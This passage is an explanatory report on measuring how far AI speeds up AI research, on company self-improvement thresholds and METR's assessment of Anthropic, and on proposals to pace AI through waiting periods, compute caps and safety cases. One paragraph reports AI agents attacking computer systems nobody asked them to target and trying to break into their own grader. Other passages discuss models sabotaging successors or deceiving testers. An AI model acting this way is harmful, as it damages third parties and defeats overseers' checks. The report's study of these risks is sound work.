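New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they define levels of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable. All three laws can give legal weight to a company's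 thresholds, but none sets a level of self-improvement at which development must stop.

### How usable the triggers are

The table checks the three companies' thresholds for the four properties that a usable trigger needs.

| Threshold | Observable? | Early enough? | Stated action | Who is bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: models could replace all researchers | Partly, since tests cover tasks better than whole jobs | Probably not | Security research, logging, testing and outside review | Anthropic, which judges its own case |
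| Anthropic: progress doubles | Only afterwards, or through private forecasts | Yes, if Anthropic acts on a sound forecast | The same | Anthropic, which judges its own case |
| OpenAI: High | Hard to measure against work in 2024 | Probably | Tighter security | OpenAI, which judges its own case |
| OpenAI: Critical | Yes, once the speed-up has lasted for months | No | Halt development until it has specified safeguards | OpenAI, which may adjust its rules if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards |
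| Google DeepMind: progress speeds up substantially | Only afterwards | Perhaps | Tighter security and a safety review | Google, which judges its own case |
| Google DeepMind: models could automate any research team | Partly | Probably not | The same | Google, which judges its own case |

OpenAI's Critical level requires the strongest action but triggers it late. Anthropic's forecast of doubled progress can trigger action early, but the action required is much weaker. A company that judges its own case also has at least as much reason to delay action as a bank supervisor does, because declaring a threshold met may cost it money.

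An earlier stage with a less burdensome action would be easier to carry out. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more measurable thresholds that trigger milder versions of its planned safeguards. For example, a company could start logging all its AI development work once models completed a tenth of its research tasks without a person checking each step. Outside auditors could verify that share from the company's records, and a false alarm would cost the company little more than storing the logs.

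## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling in the rate of AI progress, which no one can measure directly. Researchers infer it from what models can do in tests, how fast people work with them, and how fast each new generation of models improves. These indicators can diverge widely. For example, AI can write nearly all of a company's code while the company's models improve no faster than before.

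### Task tests and time horizons

Most benchmarks give a percentage score, which doesn't show how much harder one test is than another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, instead hired programmers and timed them on tasks lasting from a few seconds to many hours, according to Understanding AI. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

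*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a time horizon of 2 seconds for the 2019 model GPT-2, about 2 hours for OpenAI's o3, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The seven-month doubling time in the title is the long-run average. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 129 days for a more recent fit. At either rate, horizons grow about sevenfold a year.

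The measurements have become less precise as models have improved, because few tasks in the set are still too hard for them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The two ends of that range are more than three and a half doublings apart, or about fifteen months of progress at the recent pace. As of October, METR gave some newer models only a lower bound of 16 hours. When METR required success 80% of the time, those models' horizons were 3 to 4 hours.

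Some of the successes are also doubtful. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. In another METR study, human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed a standard benchmark, because of poor quality or broken conventions. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the design of the time-horizon test doesn't justify how heavily people rely on it.

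The test may understate what models can do on other tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that the 50% horizon in March was between a month and several years for large software tasks whose results are easy to check. The 90% horizon was much shorter. A single number therefore doesn't show how much the horizon differs between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgment, and AI research involves both.

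The best of Anthropic's own task tests in its August 2026 Risk Report had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them, according to ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

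### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial can show whether people work faster with AI by comparing work done with it to work done without it. In 2025 METR ran one with experienced open-source programmers, who took 19% longer when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The result applies to the tools of early 2025, which were far weaker than today's, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust people's own estimates.

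By METR's next trial, programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR (2026) concluded that its estimate of the speedup was probably a lower bound. For example, if AI saves a programmer 60% of the time on half of their work and 10% on the other half, it saves 35% overall, but a trial that leaves out the first half will find a saving of 10%.

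METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Some programmers now run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on each task is hard to record. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reposted by Conffab, METR calls the new data an unreliable signal of the current effect. Finding programmers willing to work without AI tools also gets harder as the tools become more useful.

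### Code counts and staff surveys

Companies have plenty of records of how their staff use AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to the eightfold figure. If the new code is as good as the old, all of these models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, but others at METR disagree.

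The disagreement is partly about what the extra code is for. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of planning and discussion. Even instant coding could then only double their code output. An eightfold rise means something else has changed, and engineers may now be writing code that was not worth writing before. One commenter on Kwa's note describes a team that now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often, so its code count rises much faster than its progress.

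Staff surveys provide self-reported estimates of how much AI raises productivity. One at Anthropic put the gain from Mythos at fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a real gain of that size would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. In May, METR (2026) found that the survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and their framing may have influenced the answers.

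Redwood Research recommends surveys run by outsiders, with more precise questions. "How much more productive are you?" could refer to hours saved, lines of code written, or how much sooner the next model will be ready. An engineer could truthfully answer "four times" for one of these and "one and a half times" for another.

### Why faster work is not equally faster progress

Suppose AI takes over 80% of the work of a research project and does it ten times faster, while people do the other 20% at their old speed. The project now takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of its former time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI does a share s of the work k times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

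1 / (1 − s + s/k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

*How many times faster the whole project goes.*

When 80% of tasks are automated, making the AI faster soon stops helping because people are the bottleneck. When AI is already very fast, most of the gain comes from automating the last human tasks. In the middle column, going from 95% to 99% automation nearly triples the speed. A company could therefore see modest gains for years and then large ones within months, without any sudden jump in what its models can do.

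The share must be measured in working time. If writing code took 30% of a researcher's day and AI now does all of it instantly, the researcher works only 1.4 times as fast, even though AI writes 100% of the code. Checking the AI's work also takes time. In the first example, if checking adds a tenth of the project's original time, the speedup falls from 3.6 times to 2.6 times.

Computing power may impose a tighter limit. Suppose a new model takes six months, three for research and three for the final training run. If the research goes 3.6 times faster but the training run doesn't, the cycle takes 3.8 months, so models arrive about 1.6 times as fast. The research may also be delayed because experiments need chips, and if ideas come 3.6 times faster, there will soon be too few chips to test them all right away.

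Forethought, a research organisation, finds that both limits would slow progress but might not stop it from accelerating. Better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs. In the example, halving the length of the training run would shorten the cycle to 2.3 months and raise the overall gain to about 2.6. The companies have the best evidence on how fast AI can find such savings.

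### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR saw some of that evidence in 2026. It assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic showed METR training metrics, computing use, staff numbers, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, forecasts for a future model, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

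Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR therefore relied on Anthropic's test scores and could not repeat the tests.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

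The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale. The research group Epoch AI maintains the original index. METR fitted one trend to the scores before October 2025 and another to those since, and compared the slopes.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
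| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval accounts for scatter in the scores but not for the choice of method, and with some methods the acceleration almost disappears. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

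Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of research has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. AI would then have made research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is less than a doubling.

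*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR had no decisive evidence of how much of the acceleration was due to AI, according to *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026). Outsiders also can't check METR's view of the bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted that analysis.

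Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, state that redactions had occurred, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to combine it. The published index is therefore only part of METR's case, and readers have to take the rest on trust. METR relies on donations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), so it has less reason than Anthropic to slant its conclusions, but it depends on companies for access.

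### The review of the August Risk Report

On the same day, METR published a second document, about what Anthropic had told the public in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said AI made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. METR also read the private version, which was less definite. It gave a central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. Brinsa writes that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

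METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are consistent because a warning threshold is supposed to be well below the level at which models become dangerous.

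The finding that risk was low in July was a reason not to panic about the models then in use, but the possibility that a threshold had already been crossed was a reason to start on whatever takes longest. The public learned of that possibility almost four months later. In May, METR had judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, so the later review shows that an outside reader with more access can reach a firmer view.

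Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further than the review and interpreted the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

### What would have happened without AI

Measuring how much AI has sped up research requires an estimate of how fast it would have gone without AI. METR's comparison uses the earlier trend as that estimate, which works only if nothing else changed in October 2025. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

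nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of online notes begun in 2024, proposes one such factor. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to explain it. Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time, but their pace roughly doubled a year later. Perhaps Anthropic was only catching up with the same training method. If AI assistance had caused a further doubling across the industry, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and nostalgebraist sees only one doubling at each company.

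This explanation fits the public data about as well as METR's does. But METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning, and still thought AI caused most of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't tell whether that data resolves the objection.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the scores quite well. METR's analysis rules out a jump with no change of slope, but not this combination. Larger models tend to score higher, so part of the apparent acceleration could come from a one-time increase in model size.

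Other developers can't serve as a control group because they use AI too. A company could get a clearer measurement by having some research teams work with last year's models for a few months. But this would slow those teams down while the company is competing with other developers, and the teams might object as strongly as the programmers in METR's trial did.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal capability index rose at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

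The share of code changes made by AI is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that AI made 91.3% of the company's code changes as of September. But only 11.9% of the requests to merge code were nearly autonomous, with fewer than three rounds of instructions from a person. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote important parts.

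A steady index shows that any contribution from AI had not yet produced an acceleration. AI may still have had an effect by offsetting a slowdown, the case that Anthropic excluded from its threshold in July.

On 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI helps the company's researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find errors. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself.

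This may not be the reversal it sounds like. METR (2026) observes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others use it only for much stronger feedback. Kavukcuoglu's remarks fit the weaker meaning, and AI can be a major factor in progress even if that progress is no faster than before. The pace may also have changed since September. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but the number of releases doesn't measure how much better each model was. An updated value of the October index would be more informative than the interview.

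Huxiu reports that AI writes 80–90% of OpenAI's code, about the same share as at Anthropic. Mowshowitz considers METR's findings consistent with what OpenAI has been saying about its own progress. The share of code written by AI can't confirm OpenAI's account, since Google DeepMind reported an even higher share alongside a steady index.

### Which indicators give the earliest warning

| Indicator | When it moves | Main weakness |
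|---|---|---|
| Task tests | Early, once a model exists | Saturate, and favour work that is easy to check |
| Share of work done without a person | Early, as staff hand over tasks | Loosely tied to the pace of progress |
| Staff surveys | Early | People misjudge their own speed |
| Randomised trials | Early in principle, late in practice | Few people will work without AI |
| Capability index, internal models | Late | Needs several models to show a change |
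| Capability index, public models | Latest | Misses models the company keeps to itself |

The capability index is closest to what Anthropic's threshold describes, but it takes months to reveal a change. dprkay puts the current slope at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before the doubling. Suppose scores scatter by 3 points around the trend and a new model arrives every two months. A cumulative-sum test that allows one false alarm per hundred models would then need three or four models, or six to eight months, to detect the doubling. By then the company would have made progress that would have taken twelve to sixteen months at the old rate.

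Outsiders wait even longer, because a model can help build its successor for months before the public learns that the model exists. For each unreleased model, METR used the date when most Anthropic employees could start using it, a date Brinsa considers among the most useful in the assessment. Companies could shorten the delay by giving auditors these dates and the models' scores as soon as they are available.

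The share of research that people still have to do is probably the early indicator that deserves the most attention. Amdahl's law implies that this share limits the overall speed-up, and the limit rises steeply as the share approaches zero. A rough version of this measure for code is the share of Google DeepMind's merge requests that still needed people, which was 88.1%. The measure would be more useful if it also covered choosing experiments and interpreting results, and if several companies counted it the same way.

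## Models and arguments about slowing AI self-improvement now

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of "pacing" AI. Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also called for pacing in September, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). Some people instead want the companies to stop at once, while others think any slowdown would be a mistake.

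### Would a pause in 2023 have helped?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies did not pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception or cheating. Amodei compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes that an extra year or two before they reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

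Option value can favor saving a pause until it would reduce risk more. Suppose society will tolerate only one year-long pause, and a year of safety research would remove 2% of the eventual risk if done on weak models but 10% if done on strong ones. Saving the pause is better if the chance of still being able to stop later is above 20%. If the early research would remove 8% of the risk instead, that chance must be above 80%. The argument therefore depends on how much more researchers can learn by waiting, and on whether society can still stop later.

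People learned a lot from AI models built after 2023. In the summer of 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to break into the program that graded their work. Researchers could not have seen this behavior in a 2023 model, and a pause would have delayed both the danger and the evidence of it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a June 2026 essay, similarly objects that pausing early stops people from finding out when the critical period will come.

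The time could also have been spent on work other than studying models. The 2023 letter called on companies and outside experts to use it to develop shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Such protocols, better security and treaty verification all take a long time to develop, but people can work on them without a pause or a powerful model to study. Governments could have started in 2023 while training continued, so the lack of preparation may have mattered more than the fact that training didn't pause.

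It is less clear that stopping is still possible. AI companies have since committed enormous sums to data centres, and Anthropic has offered its shares to the public, but company leaders now accept the case for slowing down, which they did not in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If stopping was pointless in 2023 and is infeasible in 2026, then either waiting did not preserve the option or the option never existed. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. One can ask which finding would persuade the company, just as one can ask this of officials who want more evidence before taking a precaution.

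### Waiting periods

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the period. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their successors, generation after generation, without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

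A 60-day wait before using each new model for research allows at most six rounds a year in which a new model helps build the next one. A 90-day wait allows four, and a 14-day wait allows 26. Engineers continue their research with the previous model during the wait. If the newest model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and a model 60 days older makes it 1.9 times as fast, then work that would take a year with the newest model takes only 19 days longer with the older one. The delay grows as self-improvement speeds up, because a two-month-old model is then much further behind the newest one.

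The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated these delays with a model of how AI speeds up its own development. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. This assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, which Lifland considers generous. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. Their figures fit Lifland's but are not independent evidence, because they come from the same model.

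All of these delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about two days for each day of waiting. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months, and probably longer, because the gain per day is smaller for the 60-day wait than for the 14-day one.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that waiting 14 days with each new generation of models would gain 84 days in total, assuming that six more generations remain before people lose control and that all progress stops during each wait. Häggström calls these assumptions optimistic and Anthropic's offer inadequate.

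Waiting has benefits beyond the delay itself. Two weeks of testing might reveal that a model sabotages research before it can influence its successor. Lifland also sees value in practising the technique while mistakes still do little harm. Separately, Anthropic is postponing the main training run of a new model by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this amounts to only two or three days of delay because other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

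### Caps on computing power

A company can also slow its research by giving it fewer chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of computing power that a company uses to make its models more capable. In their example, this research takes 64% of the company's computing power, and serving customers takes 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on this research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The company could use the freed chips for safety research and serving customers, so it would still earn money.

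A rough calculation gives a similar delay. Cutting research's share of the company's computing power from 64% to 15% reduces the computing power for research by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total computing power grows 2.8-fold a year, research will have as much as before after about 17 months. A fixed percentage cap lowers research computing power once but does not slow its growth.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) considers slower growth in computing power instead. In its model, halving that growth rate also halves the growth rate of AI time horizons. But the model assumes that better algorithms always require more computing power for experiments, which rules out runaway progress from software alone. If AI can find better algorithms with the chips it already has, a cap on computing power will gain less time.

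A cap needs verification. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, each company would log all its computing jobs, classify them by purpose, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the records. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that this method could not withstand determined cheating, and suggest further measures that might limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total computing power, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%.

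Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether computing power for safety research should be taken from customers or from capabilities research. In the baseline model, taking it from customers, mostly at the start, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. This seems to contradict Larsen and Dean, who would give customers more. The results differ partly because Gan assumes that the regulator must meet a deadline for every advance in capability, which rules out a long delay even if that would be much safer.

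| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one training run by 6 weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
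| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

*Delays estimated by AI Futures Project researchers. The figures for waits and for the training run are medians of wide ranges.*

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two of these researchers, elifland and romeo (2026), judge compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, as self-improvement speeds up.

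The choice of model changes the forecast more than any measure in the table does. The AI Futures Project's median forecast is that AI could automate nearly all white-collar work by July 2027. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the model by assuming that AI improves only slowly at judging whether a good test result will be useful in the real world. That moved the forecast to February 2029. When AI improved at that judgment as fast as the original model assumes, the forecast was June 2027, twenty months earlier. If ronbodkin is right, companies and governments have more time to prepare, but nobody can yet measure that kind of judgment well enough to be sure.

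### Stopping when a safety argument fails

Waiting periods and caps slow harmless research as much as dangerous research. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. In one version, a company must show convincingly that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors reject the argument, the company stops until it has dealt with their objections. The delay depends on the evidence, so it could range from nothing to several years.

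*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's main objections. Nobody knows how to show that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so the auditors' decisions would depend on contestable judgments. Companies would face heavy pressure to continue and might get official approval for dangerous work. The rule might also stop them too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that might be weaker than expected.

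Even a perfect test of whether a model is safe to use would miss some dangers. Thieves could steal a company's methods and build a dangerous model. A promise to stop later is also less convincing to a rival than stopping now, and a sudden pause at the last moment would leave little time to negotiate. Westover prefers simpler rules for now, such as making companies wait six months before using new models for AI research, or capping the computing power for that research at either zero or 10% of what they use for it at the end of 2026.

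The project's objection is mostly about timing. In August, in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that their best guess at the ideal system was a limit on risk enforced by outside assessors. They proposed starting with easier measures because assessors need time to prepare. Their example of a limit is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed exactly at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%.

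Simple rules such as a fixed 60-day delay also have a weakness, since a model that would sabotage its successor could still do so after the delay ends. The delay helps only if someone uses it to look for problems and can extend it after finding one. This is a reason to combine fixed delays with some power to block a model, even if the tests are poor.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, would check whether AI companies keep their promises, including promises to slow down, but would not slow AI by themselves. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators, and Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September, supports similar steps across the industry. He cites bank supervision as a precedent. But Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors still acted too late, so access is of limited use if nobody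 has to act on the evaluators' findings.

### Bostrom's model of the best time

Waiting also risks lives, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. If it would raise people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone was below 97%. If it would raise remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

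These figures compare launching now with never launching. In the timing model, about 2.5% of people die each year while the world waits, and safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. The best time to launch is when that chance has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. The rate at which the risk decays is r, which is about 0.105 if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The model then recommends launching once the risk is down to 19%. If research removes 50% of the risk each year, it recommends waiting until the risk is 3.4%, because each year of waiting gains more.

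| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

*How long to wait before launching superintelligence in Bostrom's basic model.*

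In the model, the longest waits are best when the initial risk is high and safety progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, waiting is nearly useless, and if it is very fast, waiting soon becomes unnecessary. Discounting the future can lengthen the wait, because it gives less weight to the centuries of life that a launch might bring. With a discount rate of 3%, an initial risk of 50% and no safety progress, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

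A more detailed version assumes that safety research goes fastest just after researchers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. Bostrom therefore suggests an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until that point and then pausing briefly, often for months or a few years, before full deployment.

Amodei similarly argues about 2023 that time is more useful once there is something to study. But Bostrom's pause comes when the system is most valuable and competitors may be close behind. If the system can deceive its testers by then, studying it may also reveal less than he assumes. A company that uses the system to build its successor has already begun a dangerous kind of deployment, even if it has not released anything.

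The model counts only people alive today. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that a full judgment would need to consider other factors, such as the risk to humanity's whole future. If the initial risk is 20% and research removes 10% of it each year, the model's best delay is eight months. That rises to about 28 years if we also count future generations, value their survival at ten times the 1,400 years that each living person could gain, and assume they lose nothing by waiting.

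Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years if people could expect other treatments for ageing soon, but he does not estimate how likely such treatments are. He also says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again, and a pause that covers only some developers might move the work to less careful ones.

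### Slowing down alone

Amodei wants the law to impose the longer waiting period on everyone, because rivals could carry on while Anthropic waited. Some agreements between companies to limit the pace would also be legally difficult without government support. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do.

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead is only a few months, which limits how long the pause can last.

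A law could cap the computing power that American companies use for research without binding Chinese ones. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company may have about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese rival, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If the same relationship holds for smaller budgets, cutting research from 64% to 15% of the American company's computing power would make its research about 0.9 times as fast as the Chinese rival's. After a year under the cap, the American company's lead would shrink by a little over a month.

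This supports Parrack's conclusion that the United States can slow down for at least a year without losing its lead. But the calculation assumes that the Chinese company spends 64% of its own computing power on research, that it cannot pool resources with others, and that export controls on chips hold. Theft could erase the lead whether or not American companies slow down, although a slowdown would give them time to improve their security. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from.

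Researchers at the AI Futures Project think that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead is much shorter than that, so they think an international agreement is probably necessary. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international restraint, but notes that advanced AI depends on chips from a very specific supply chain. This gives governments that want an agreement some leverage.

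### Stop, slow down or carry on

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went beyond its 2023 letter and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it.

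Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour would still take the car over the edge, so the driver should stop. The comparison is apt if nobody can see the edge. Slowing down is more useful if it gives the driver time to locate the edge, which Amodei expects safety research to do. Stopping would not reveal the edge either unless people used the time to look for it.

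Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risks very small but doesn't really argue for it. Anthropic tries to stay near the front so that others will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz says that this also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that the practices they copy are still far from adequate.

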